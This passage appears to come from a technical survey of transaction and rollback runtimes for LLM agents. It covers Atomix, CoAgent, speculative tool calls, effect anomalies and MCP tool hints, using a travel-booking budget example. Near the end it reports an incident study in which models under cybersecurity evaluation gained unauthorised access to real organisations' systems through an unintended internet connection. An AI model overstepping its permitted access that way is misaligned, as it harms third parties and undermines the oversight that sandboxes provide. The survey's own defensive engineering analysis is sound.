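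Atomix also raises a version number only when one of its own transactions commits, so if a receptionist changes the booking by hand, the number stays the same and the check passes. And if the booking is in the hotel's system, where the call runs immediately, the hotel can see B's new date before B commits. Atomix then needs a second call to restore the old date.

### The trip as one transaction

For the trip with the 1,500-euro budget, Atomix books the hotel at once because the adapter has labelled the booking reversible, but it holds the flight purchase and the email. When the agent has finished, the orchestrator seals the transaction, and the developer's budget function adds the 700 euros for the hotel to the 900 for the flight. The total of 1,600 euros is over budget, so Atomix cancels the hotel at no loss to the travellers and drops the flight purchase and the email.

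If the adapter had labelled the flight reversible, Atomix would have bought the ticket immediately. The 900 euros would have been lost even though the seal, the frontiers and the budget function worked as before. The trip is therefore safe only if the adapter gates the purchase.

In a test with 22 attempts that broke a rule of the task, Atomix committed all 22 when it ran without a developer's check and none when it ran with the check. For the trip, that check has to use a quoted fare because the airline hasn't sold the ticket yet. The fare could rise before release, so the runtime should send a maximum price with the order if the airline accepts one.

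If two agents instead book the flight and the hotel in separate transactions, both bookings pass because each costs less than 1,500 euros. The developer can prevent this by having both adapters name the trip's budget as a resource. If the flight commits first, it lowers the budget to 600 euros. The hotel transaction then fails its version check, and its agent tries again with 600 euros to spend. The trip stays within budget, but the flight is already final and there may be no room at that price. Putting both bookings in one transaction avoids that risk.

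### Recovery from injected faults

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery by running GPT-4.1 on the retail customer-service tasks of τ-bench, with up to 30 steps per task. They made calls fail before or after taking effect, time out, arrive twice, or fail during compensation, at a set rate. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it without residue, duplicates or failed compensations.

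They compared Atomix with their own implementations of other methods. Checkpoint replay restores the saved workflow and repeats its calls. Try-confirm-cancel reserves something first and then confirms or releases it. The table shows clean successes in per cent, from 10 runs without faults and 30 at each fault rate:

| Method | No faults | 10% of calls | 30% of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60 | 73 | 57 |
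| Checkpoint replay | 60 | 63 | 53 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 60 | 40 | 3 |
| Saga | 60 | 37 | 7 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 60 | 33 | 3 |
| Atomix without frontiers | 60 | 30 | 3 |
| Version check and retry | 60 | 23 | 7 |
| No transactions | 50 | 27 | 0 |

At the 30 per cent rate, Atomix succeeded in 17 runs and checkpoint replay in 16, a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger test at the 10 per cent rate, where they succeeded in 59 and 54 per cent of 114 runs. Atomix scored higher with some faults than with none, which shows that the samples are noisy. The low scores without frontiers are puzzling, because these runs were mostly sequential and had little conflicting work for a frontier to hold back.

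The gap between Atomix and the other methods was sometimes narrower. On web tasks with GPT-5 at 30 per cent faults, Atomix reached 57 per cent, checkpoint replay reached 53, and lock, log and rollback reached 48. On desktop tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, Atomix and checkpoint replay both reached 37 per cent, and lock, log and rollback reached 32.

These rates are meant as a stress test, not as estimates of how often calls fail in production. The benefit of transactions also depends on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts of three and affected about 12 per cent of calls, Atomix succeeded in 67 per cent of runs, compared with 60 per cent for an agent without transactions. Outages often make several calls in a row fail, so the benefit in practice could be closer to this seven-point difference.

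### Invalid emails and conflicting changes

Atomix does better than checkpoint replay when a task includes an email. In one test, Atomix held back 500 invalid emails, 100 for each of five causes, such as a failed tool or an outdated read. Sagas sent 400 invalid emails in the same test, because the email had usually left before the saga failed. Checkpoint replay sent 200, all after failed tools or timeouts.

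Try-confirm-cancel and the method with a lock, a log and rollback also sent no wrong emails once the researchers had written the code that holds the email. They estimate that this code takes about 50 lines per tool for try-confirm-cancel and about 30 for the other method, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. Atomix therefore takes developers less work than these two methods but prevented no more wrong emails.

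In another test, four agents worked on the same order, some cancelling it and others changing its address. A violation occurred when both changes went through although each agent had planned without the other's. The table shows averages over 100 runs:

| Method | Violations per run | Wait on the same order | Wait on different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Lock for the whole workflow | 0 | 112 ms | 45 ms |
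| Lock for each call | 4.91 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Version check and retry | 0 | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| No transactions | 4.97 | 0 ms | 0 ms |

Mohammadi and colleagues object that the plain version check stays safe by rejecting work. It rejected three commits per run when GPT-4o-mini planned for four agents. However, Atomix also aborts and repeats transactions that have read outdated information, and its zero wait does not mean that conflicting work runs in parallel. In a separate test, Atomix completed 5.1 transactions per step when they used different resources and 1.7 when they all used the same one. With a lock for the whole workflow, one transaction completed per step in both cases.

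The researchers also tested Atomix with parts removed. Violations rose to 4.8 per run when it didn't register reads and to 4.9 when it didn't check them for changes. Replacing the separate frontiers with one global lock kept it safe but raised the wait to 113 milliseconds. These results show that the version check is necessary and that separate frontiers save time, but not how many violations the frontiers prevent, since the plain version check also had no violations.

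The last test combined faults, conflicts and a confirmation that can't be taken back. Four agents worked on two orders, and a run was clean only if it had no violation, outdated write, wrongly sent confirmation or duplicate. At a fault rate of 10 per cent, 84 per cent of 300 Atomix runs were clean. Atomix was statistically tied with the plain version check (82 per cent), the workflow lock (81 per cent) and try-confirm-cancel (79 per cent). Sagas reached 68 per cent and checkpoint replay 63 per cent. At a fault rate of 30 per cent, 62 to 65 per cent of runs were clean for the first four methods, compared with about 25 per cent for sagas and checkpoint replay.

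The case for Atomix is that it is as safe as the best methods but avoids the workflow lock's waits and the extra code that try-confirm-cancel needs. The lock's waits grow when a real model does the planning. In 30 runs with GPT-4o-mini, agents waited 1,651 milliseconds per run under the lock and 635 under Atomix.

All of this ran in a single-process prototype of about 2,000 lines, which can easily track which work is still pending. A company running agents on many servers would need a shared store of frontiers and a replicated log of effects, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe but haven't built.

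### Calls that run early on a guess

A runtime can also create provisional work to save time. In *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025), a fast model guesses the reply to a slow call, and the runtime uses the guess to start the next call early. When the real reply arrives, the runtime keeps the early result if the agent would have made the same call. Otherwise, it discards the result and continues as usual.

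Suppose an airline's flight search takes 20 seconds. A small model guesses that the best flight lands on Tuesday, so the runtime searches for hotels from Tuesday. If the guess is right, the hotel prices are ready when the flight search ends. If the flight lands on Wednesday, the runtime has wasted one search.

In a long task, the running time as a share of the usual time is

1 − *p*/(1 + *p*) × α/(α + β),

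where *p* is the chance that the early call is the right one, and α and β are the speeds of the guessing model and the real calls. With *p* = 0.55 and an instant guess, the saving is 35 per cent. It can't exceed half, because the runtime guesses only one step ahead. In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, Ye and colleagues predicted up to 55 per cent of next calls correctly and saved up to 20 per cent of the time.

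Their method assumes that a wrong early call has no visible effect outside the system or that the runtime can roll it back. They warn against guessing when the call deletes records or places orders. They accept repairs such as a refund, so a hotel booking with free cancellation would qualify.

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, sets a stricter condition. A call may run on a guess only if at least one of these is true:

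- it has no side effects, like a search;
- the corrected call will overwrite whatever the wrong one did;
- the runtime holds its effect until the guess proves right.

Saving the correct itinerary under the trip's number overwrites the wrong one, but booking the right hotel leaves the wrong booking in place.

Only calls that pass this test go on to a comparison of costs. The runtime starts a call early if

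*P* × *L* − (1 − *P*) × *C* ≥ (1 − *a*) × *C*.

*P* is the chance that the guess is useful, *L* the value of the time saved, and *C* the cost of the model's tokens. The operator sets *a* between 0, which favours saving money, and 1, which favours saving time. Suppose a hotel search has a 60 per cent chance of saving time worth 5 cents and costs 2 cents. The left side is 3 − 0.8 = 2.2 cents. With *a* at 0.5, the right side is 1 cent. The left side is larger, so the search runs early.

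The formula would also give 2.2 cents for a flight purchase with the same token cost, because it leaves out the 900 euros. Fareed therefore applies the test for side effects first, whatever the formula gives. He checked the formulas with synthetic numbers, not on working agents.

One might hope that a runtime could skip such labels and run a call early whenever it is confident enough. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMEM*, tested this idea. Their system drafts the next call from similar calls the user has made before. In a simulation with 14 tools that are unsafe to run early and seven safe ones, they compared three rules on streams of 400 calls:

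| Rule for running a draft early | Wrong irreversible calls | Early calls that did no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run every draft | 124 | 255 |
| Run drafts of unsafe tools only if they closely match the request | 40 | 244 |
| Run only tools whose declared effects are safe | 0 | 214 |

The zero holds by construction, because the last rule never runs an unsafe tool early. As with Atomix, this depends on the labels being right. The simulation mainly shows that about 41 correct calls have to wait under this rule. Song and colleagues' replays of real model output are stronger evidence against relying on confidence. In those replays, some wrong drafts had a similarity score of 0.9995 out of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 let through 33 to 60 per cent of the wrong drafts. A request to pay one supplier can look almost identical to last week's request to pay another.

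When an agent tries several alternatives before choosing one, Atomix gives each its own transaction. It commits the chosen one, aborts the others, and only then raises the frontiers. In tests with 2 to 16 alternatives, the rejected ones left no files, database rows or emails behind. If an agent tries three combinations of flight and hotel in parallel and the adapter gates the flights, Atomix buys one ticket instead of three.

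### CoAgent: notifying an agent instead of aborting it

When Atomix aborts a transaction because of an outdated read, the agent may lose minutes of work, even if only one detail has changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent repair that detail instead.

In the paper's main example, agent A must find and repair every service in a Kubernetes cluster that runs a faulty version of its program. Agent B must create a test copy of one of these services. A lists the faulty services before the copy exists, and B reads the original service's version before A repairs that service. Both agents report success, but the copy runs the faulty version.

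This couldn't have happened if the agents had worked one after the other. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. Giving the agents separate things to change wouldn't have prevented the conflict, because they already changed different things. *Position: Multi-Agent Systems Should Prioritize Concurrency Control* argues that many apparent failures of coordination between agents are conflicts like this one.

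CoAgent fixes an order when the agents start, here A before B, and aims for the result that this order would have produced:

1. Changes take effect at once, and each tool prepares a way to reverse its change before making it. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy.
2. If A changes something that B has already read, CoAgent sends B a notice with the new value. B's model judges whether this affects its work and repairs only the affected part. In the example, B corrects the version of its copy and keeps the rest.
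3. If B has already changed something that A then changes, CoAgent can undo B's change and apply A's first.
4. If a call can't be reversed, CoAgent holds it until every earlier agent has committed.

Notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. Otherwise, two agents could keep reacting to each other's changes forever. For example, if one sets *x* to half of *y* while the other sets *y* to half of *x*, each change would trigger another. With a fixed order, the later agent adjusts its number once and both stop.

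Lyu and colleagues tested ten pairs of office and cloud tasks with DeepSeek v4 flash, running each pair ten times per method. Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly. With locks held until commit, the agents were 1.04 times as fast as when they worked one after the other, because they read widely at the start and then blocked each other. Restarting an agent after each conflict was 0.93 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.83 times as many tokens. CoAgent was 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

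In five of CoAgent's 100 runs, the agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered. Lyu and colleagues' proof that CoAgent produces the right order assumes that agents judge notices correctly, so the guarantee does not hold in those runs. Atomix uses a version check instead of the agent's judgement. Lyu and colleagues also wrote the second task of each pair to conflict with the first. In ordinary work with fewer conflicts, restarts would be rarer and CoAgent's advantage probably smaller.

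CoAgent works best where most changes have an inverse. Lyu and colleagues claim that agents can produce one for almost every external change. In their Kubernetes tests, all 12 tools that change something had an inverse, but Kubernetes makes changes unusually easy to reverse, as it did for STRATUS. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels, more than half of the tools that change outside state are marked irreversible, which suggests that the claim won't hold for agents in general.

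Both CoAgent and Atomix need a record of what each agent reads, but an agent with a command line can read files without leaving one. Lyu and colleagues cite a measurement from *S-Bus* in which monitoring software missed 74 per cent of reads in coding tasks. CoAgent therefore replaces the command line with tools that declare what they read and change. A second agent, which may inspect the system but not change it, writes these tools on request. With DeepSeek v4 pro, agents with such tools solved 63 of 71 cloud tasks, while an agent with an ordinary command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to the list of tools, which gave the agents hints about what to check, so the result provides little evidence about conflicts.

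They also criticise Atomix for not tracking information that an agent carries in its conversation. Suppose an agent reads the trip's budget in one transaction and relies on memory for it in the next. The second transaction doesn't read the budget, so Atomix has no version to check. CoAgent would notify the agent if an earlier agent changed the budget.

CoAgent wouldn't protect the 900 euros in the trip example, though. Suppose one agent books the flight, a second books the hotel, and the flight agent comes first in the order. CoAgent lets the flight purchase through immediately because there is no earlier agent. The hotel agent then gets a notice that 600 euros remain and has to find a cheaper room. Both systems hold irreversible calls to keep the agents in order, but Atomix also holds them until the task has passed its checks.

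### Committing one step at a time in data agents

Mistakes can also spread within a single agent's work when a failed attempt leaves files and notes that mislead the next one. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, address this problem by adapting the four standard properties of database transactions (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) to agents whose steps vary from run to run. A step's result has to fit the task and the evidence, but the agent may reach it in different ways.

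ACID-Agent analyses collections of data files in cycles. In each cycle, the agent explores the data with read-only code, runs its analysis, and then validates the result. If validation succeeds, ACID-Agent adds the step to its workspace and memory. If not, it keeps the failed step out of both and tries again, at most twice.

As part of validation, ACID-Agent checks whether the agent's code is based on what the agent found. A small language model calculates how probable the code is with and without the agent's notes from exploring the data. For example, if the code keeps only records from 2019 and the notes make that choice much more probable, the data probably support it. If the notes make little difference, the agent may have invented the year, and ACID-Agent tries again. It also retries after an execution error or a negative review by a language model.

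Sun and colleagues tested ACID-Agent on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, and compared it with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running on the same models:

| Model | Claude Code, score | ACID-Agent, score | Claude Code, cost | ACID-Agent, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0% | 74.6% | $0.08 | $0.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.12 | $0.61 |

The gain was much smaller with the stronger model, and the cost rose fivefold. The researchers tested which parts helped using only the environmental tasks and the Qwen model. ACID-Agent scored 90.0 per cent on these tasks, but 78.3 per cent when failed steps could enter the workspace and memory. Taking the majority answer from three Claude Code runs gave 75.2 per cent and used more than twice as many tokens as ACID-Agent, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. But ACID-Agent's lead over Claude Code had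 been among its largest on these tasks, so keeping failed steps out may help less on others.

The tests cover one agent working on files, which the system can discard. Sun and colleagues also propose rules for agents that work in parallel and compensation for outside effects, but they report no tests of either. ACID-Agent also commits after each cycle, so it groups less work together than the trip requires. A cycle that bought the flight could pass validation and commit before the agent had looked at any hotels.

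## Effects that escape staging and undo

Trofimov and Novikov list eight ways a task can end with the wrong external effects, and call them anomalies. Three begin with a call whose outcome is unknown. The other five can occur even when every call succeeds and every reply arrives.

### Five anomalies that need no failed call

Residue is any effect that remains after a transaction is aborted. A 900-euro flight may stay booked after the trip is aborted because no compensation exists. Residue can also remain because the runtime never ran a compensation, or because the compensation worked only in part, as when a hotel refunds 650 of 700 euros. A runtime can at least report what remains. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this in Atomix by making 30 per cent of compensations fail. In 600 trials, Atomix flagged all 43 transactions that left residue. In another 600 trials with this reporting switched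 off, it reported all 36 such transactions as clean.

An effect can also go out before the task is settled, which Trofimov and Novikov call premature externalization. In their example, an agent sends a job offer while approval is pending, and the manager then refuses. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the runtime guarantees. A saga guarantees only compensation, so it may send the offer early and a withdrawal later. A runtime that guarantees provisional work stays private has to hold the offer until the manager decides.

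In contaminated speculation, a committed effect depends on something that the runtime later withdraws. For example, an agent might send invitations to an event, and the runtime might then discard the branch that reserved the room. Trofimov and Novikov compare this to a "dirty read" in a database, where a program uses a value that another transaction then rolls back. Labelling the invitations as reversible wouldn't help, because the harm comes from their dependence on the reservation. Guests may already be travelling to the wrong place when the runtime retracts the invitations.

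Releases can conflict when two agents act without coordinating. For example, two coding agents may start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible updates, so the result depends on which update arrives last. Effects do not conflict if they commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. Commuting is different from being safe to repeat. Two additions to a counter commute, but repeating one changes the total. Deleting a file is safe to repeat, but deleting it before someone writes to it gives a different result from deleting it afterward.

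Whether two effects commute can also depend on the state they act on. A budget of 2,000 euros covers both the flight and the hotel, so the agent can book them in either order. With 1,500 euros, whichever booking comes second should fail, so the order matters.

The last anomaly, phantom compensation, occurs when an outside party acts on an effect before the agent undoes it. For example, an agent may withdraw an offer to a supplier after the supplier has ordered materials in response. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier's order stands. The runtime didn't place that order, so it has no record of it and no call that would cancel it. The supplier may also use an agent, which could react to the offer within seconds.

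Trofimov and Novikov don't claim that the list of eight anomalies is complete, and they deliberately exclude some problems. An agent that books a hotel in the wrong city, for example, has made a planning mistake but caused none of the anomalies.

### What current runtimes cover

Trofimov and Novikov compared six systems with their list. Five have appeared here already, and the sixth, Shepherd, supports agents that supervise other agents. A dash means that they list no coverage:

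| Runtime | Unknown outcomes | Residue | Early release and withdrawn dependencies | Conflicts and outside reactions | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRFence | Partial: duplicates | – | – | – | Nobody has built it |
| RAC | – | Partial | – | – | It doesn't hold calls or send idempotency keys |
| Atomix | Partial | Yes | Yes | Partial: conflicts | It can't release several effects as one |
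| Cordon | Partial | Yes | Partial: early release | – | It works within one task |
| CoAgent | – | – | – | Partial: conflicts | It prevents only some conflicts |
| Shepherd | – | – | – | – | It grades effects by reversibility and logs the irreversible ones, but guarantees nothing |

The table summarises the coverage each system's designers state, under their own assumptions. It doesn't report proofs or results from a common test. For example, a "Yes" under residue holds only if every compensation is correct and succeeds. In Atomix, that depends on the developer who wrote the adapter.

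None of the six runtimes controls how outsiders react, and none covers the whole list. More engineering could close some of these gaps. Three other gaps follow from the limits on what a runtime can do with tools it doesn't control. Trofimov and Novikov derive these three from their own definitions, without formal proofs.

### Conflicts between irreversible effects

Trofimov and Novikov argue that no general method can repair the conflict when two agents release irreversible effects whose result depends on their order and nothing has enforced an order. A repair would have to produce the state that one of the two orders would have led to. This usually means undoing one effect and reapplying it after the other, but an irreversible effect can't be undone.

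The trip shows this if the hotel is non-refundable too. The budget is 1,500 euros, and one agent buys the flight for 900 while another pays 700 for the room. If the flight agent had gone first, the hotel agent would have had 600 euros left and looked for a cheaper room. If the hotel agent had gone first, the flight agent would have looked for a fare of 800 euros or less. Once both have paid, the runtime can't reach either of those outcomes.

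Some conflicts of this kind can be repaired. If two agents email the travellers different meeting points, a third email can name the right one, provided the travellers read it in time. Trofimov and Novikov allow for this, because their claim concerns general repair. The third email works only because someone knows how people treat contradictory messages, and that knowledge does not help with a double payment. The problem also disappears if one of the two effects is reversible. If the hotel is refundable, the runtime can cancel it, keep the flight, and let the hotel agent choose again with 600 euros.

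If neither effect is reversible, the runtime has to prevent the conflict. It needs a mediator that receives both calls and orders them before release. CoAgent acts as a mediator when it holds an irreversible call until earlier agents have committed. A provider can also mediate calls to its own resources, as an airline does when it sells the last seat only once.

No provider has access to the trip's budget, so the company that runs the agents has to supply that mediator. It works only for those who use it, and a colleague who books the hotel by phone can still exceed the budget. Instructions to a single agent don't help, because whether two effects commute depends on both of them.

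### People who have already reacted

A compensating action can undo only effects that the runtime caused. Trofimov and Novikov argue that once a supplier has acted on an offer, withdrawing the offer doesn't undo what the supplier did in response.

The company can still pay for the supplier's materials, and businesses do settle such cases this way. But someone has to find out who reacted and agree on an amount with them, and a runtime can do neither by itself. A person can phone a single supplier, but if the agent published a wrong price on a public website, the company may never learn who made plans because of it.

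People who reacted to an effect can sometimes reverse what they did. A traveller who booked a week's leave after the confirmation email can cancel the leave when the correction arrives. The runtime can't do this for them and receives no report of whether they succeeded, so it can't guarantee that the harm is repaired, even when repair is possible.

A runtime can keep effects from escaping staging and undo by controlling who can observe them before they are final. For example, holding a confirmation email until the order is final keeps the supplier from seeing it early. If something has to go out sooner, marking the offer "subject to approval" gives the supplier a reason to wait, although the supplier may buy the materials anyway.

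People can see a provisional effect and act on it before it is undone. Suppose a hotel holds its last room for an agent and shows the date as full, so another traveler books elsewhere. If the agent then releases the hold, the room is free again, but the hotel has already lost that traveler's booking. Trofimov and Novikov therefore want providers to declare who can see a hold as well as when it expires.

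### Releasing several irreversible calls together

Suppose the agent finds a non-refundable room for 600 euros. With the 900-euro flight, the total is exactly 1,500, so the trip passes the budget check. Atomix has held both purchases until now, and it releases them one after the other:

1. The airline accepts the purchase and issues the ticket.
2. The hotel rejects the booking because its last room has just gone.
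3. The runtime retries, and the hotel rejects every attempt.

If the runtime now treats the task as committed, the travellers have a flight but no room. If it aborts, they lose 900 euros. Atomix stops after a limited number of retries and records a "partial commit" that lists which effects went out and which failed, so that a person can take over.

Reversing the order doesn't help, because the airline could then refuse after the travellers have paid for the room. Checking availability just before the release makes a failure less likely but doesn't rule it out.

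Ordering the calls does help if only one purchase is irreversible, because the runtime can make the reversible booking first. The confirmation email is also irreversible, but the runtime can send it last and keep retrying, because a late email does little harm. The limit therefore matters most when at least two calls are irreversible and each provider can refuse permanently.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a runtime above the tools can't avoid partial commits, and that sagas and workflow engines such as Temporal have the same limit. Only the providers can remove it. They would have to split a purchase into two steps, prepare and confirm:

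1. The runtime asks the airline and the hotel to prepare. Each checks whatever could make the purchase fail, sets the seat or room aside, and promises to honour a later confirmation.
2. If either refuses, the runtime releases the other, and nobody has paid.
3. If both agree, the runtime saves its decision to disk and confirms both purchases.
4. If the hotel's system is down at that moment, the runtime repeats the confirmation until it gets through. The room is still available because the hotel has promised it.

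This works because a provider can refuse only while nothing is final. However, the provider has to keep its promise even if the runtime crashes between the two steps. The airline would then have to keep the seat empty until the runtime recovers, without knowing how long that will take.

Holds that expire limit how long unconfirmed bookings tie up seats and rooms, but there is a small chance that one hold will lapse after the other booking is confirmed. Suppose a runtime holds a flight and a hotel room until noon. It confirms the flight at 11:58, but the hotel's system is down from 11:57 to 12:05. By the time the hotel can receive the confirmation, the hold has lapsed and another guest may have the room. Confirming hours before the deadline makes this unlikely, though a long enough outage would still cause it.

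According to Mohammadi and colleagues, ordinary web services, mail servers and file operations offer no such steps. Travel companies have a commercial reason to offer holds because customers want time to decide. An email service has less reason to, since the sender can wait to send the message until everything else is settled.

### Tasks that need a real response

Suppose an agent wants a hotel to lower its price from 700 to 600 euros. If the runtime holds the request and returns "queued", the agent doesn't find out whether the hotel would agree. A simulated hotel would only return a model's guess at the answer. The real hotel can quote its normal price, but it won't publish the lowest price it would accept. It also can't hold a room on terms nobody has agreed to.

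Trofimov and Novikov write that a runtime can check a rule before it releases a call only if it can observe the relevant values without causing an effect. It can check a fare this way, because the airline quotes it to anyone who asks, but not the other side's reaction to an offer, which exists only after the offer has gone out. For a negotiation, they write, the best a runtime can guarantee may be to act first and compensate later.

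Compensation is weak here too. If the agent offers 600 euros and then withdraws the offer, the hotel still knows the travellers were willing to pay that much and can use this in the next round.

When an agent negotiates a purchase, the runtime can let it exchange non-binding messages with a ceiling of, for example, 600 euros, and hold only the final acceptance. The agent gets real answers, and the user approves the one step that costs money. This works only if the other side treats the messages as non-binding. An auctioneer can accept a bid at once, so the runtime has to treat a bid as an irreversible purchase and check the amount before the agent sends it.

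### When the label is wrong

All of these safeguards depend on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues repeated their test of 500 invalid emails with the email tool mislabelled as reversible, Atomix released 300 of them, compared with none under the correct label.

The 300 leaked emails came from three of the five causes of failure in the test: a rejected alternative, an outdated read and a timeout. No emails leaked when another tool failed or the developer's check rejected the task. This is surprising, because emails should be sent as soon as the tool is called, and is probably due to when the test made each task fail.

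In a further test, the researchers introduced four kinds of error into the adapters and ran each 200 times:

| Error in the adapter | Result in 200 trials | How it could look on the trip |
|---|---|---|
| It names too broad a resource | No harmful effects, but less work can run in parallel | Each booking reserves "all trips", so other trips wait |
| It names too narrow a resource | 66 violations of the task's rules | A booking names the room but not the shared budget |
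| It gives the wrong effect class | 17 irreversible effects leaked | The non-refundable flight counts as reversible |
| It supplies no compensation | 35 irreversible effects leaked, with an alert | Nobody has written the hotel cancellation |

Only the first error is safe. Atomix enforces the labels it receives but cannot check whether they are correct. The rates are a poor guide to other settings because the damage depends on how often tasks abort. For example, a mislabeled flight booking does no harm if the trip goes ahead.

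Wrong labels are hard to notice because a tool with the wrong effect class behaves normally whenever a task succeeds. The mistake may come to light only when the runtime first tries to undo something. Developers can look for such mistakes by deliberately aborting tasks on test accounts and checking which effects remain. Mohammadi and colleagues built a set of tests for resource names, which covers part of the problem. Tools that check labels more widely remain future work.

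Trofimov and Novikov exclude wrong labels from their model. Their list of eight anomalies covers only what can go wrong when tools behave as declared, so one wrong entry in an adapter could still cause a 900-euro loss in a runtime that prevented all eight.

### What tools declare about themselves

A runtime would need fewer hand-written labels if tools came with reliable descriptions of their effects. MCP's four optional hints are the closest thing to a common format for such descriptions.

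According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post by the protocol's maintainers, a client should assume that a tool with no hints changes things, may destroy something, isn't safe to repeat and interacts with outside systems. Clients differ in how strictly they follow this cautious default.

To find out how servers use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 servers. They excluded about half because these had no remote address and would have had to be installed first. They requested tool lists from the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. The lists contained 98,291 tools in total, with a median of 11 per server.

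One publisher, listed as pipeworx-io, supplied 44,227 of these tools, or 45 per cent, and set all four hints on every one. The table shows how much this changes the picture:

| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without this publisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints set | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Only reads, not destructive, safe to repeat, deals with the outside world | 39.9% | 7.3% |
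| "Destructive" hint set where it applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Tool declares that it may destroy something | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The combination in the fourth row is this publisher's template. Excluding that template, the most common choice is to set no hints. The last two rows, which matter most for undo, hardly change with this exclusion. Servers set the "destructive" hint on 65.8 per cent of all tools, but mostly on tools that only read, where it has no meaning.

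The census leaves out tools that people install on their own machines, which may differ from the remote ones. The researchers also read the declarations without calling any tool, so they measured how often servers set the hints, not how often the hints are true. Some tools may be safer than their hints suggest, for instance because they recognise duplicates internally, but a runtime that relies on the hints can't use that extra safety.

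Even complete and accurate hints would be too coarse for the trip, because the flight, the hotel and the email would probably all have the same four values.

Trofimov and Novikov compared the hints with what a runtime needs to prevent each anomaly. The hints cover only duplicate prevention, and only partly, because a tool can declare that repeating a call is safe but has no field for an idempotency key. They don't cover status queries, compensation, holds, the order of conflicting calls or who can see an effect. A provider can explain these in a tool's description or input format, but a runtime then has to interpret them separately for each tool.

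New hints might not solve this. The maintainers warn that a server can declare a tool read-only and have it delete files anyway, so clients must treat hints from untrusted servers as untrusted. They also suggest asking whether a proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If it is useful only when true, it belongs in a layer that can enforce it, such as the runtime or the authorisation system. By that test, "refundable until midnight" should not be a hint, because an agent that relies on it to book loses 700 euros if it is false. Trofimov and Novikov similarly call for reusable contracts between agents and tools that distinguish established properties from assumed and unknown ones.

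A new version of the protocol came out on 28 July 2026, one day after the census snapshot, and the changelog in Model Context Protocol (2026) lists no change to the four hints. The new version moves tasks, the experimental feature for looking up the status of long calls, into an official extension. It also no longer lets a client resume a broken response. The client has to send the request again under a new request ID, so that ID can't protect against a second booking, and a tool that changes something still needs its own idempotency key.

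Model Context Protocol's listed changes for the version after that concern authorisation and a metadata field that the July version dropped by accident. According to its charter, a Model Context Protocol interest group is discussing whether to allow annotations that change between calls, or annotations on a tool's response. Either would help the hotel, whose booking reply could then include the cancellation deadline. The group can only make recommendations, and most of the proposals the maintainers listed in March concern trust, secrets and unsafe output.

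### Calls that never reach the runtime

Atomix can hold or reverse only the calls that pass through its adapters. If the agent also has a command line and a saved password for the airline's website, it can buy the flight with a short script. The budget check, the effect classes and the held email don't apply to that purchase. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore recommend giving agents only the access they need and keeping an audit log. For the trip, this would mean storing the airline password where only the adapter can use it.

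A boundary can also be open by mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside partner left test environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

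A runtime that relies on shadow execution can let effects escape if its copy of the environment has an open network connection. Before the agent starts, the runtime can try to reach an outside address from inside the copy and refuse to continue if the attempt succeeds. A single attempt tests only one route, so the operator also needs a network log outside the copy.
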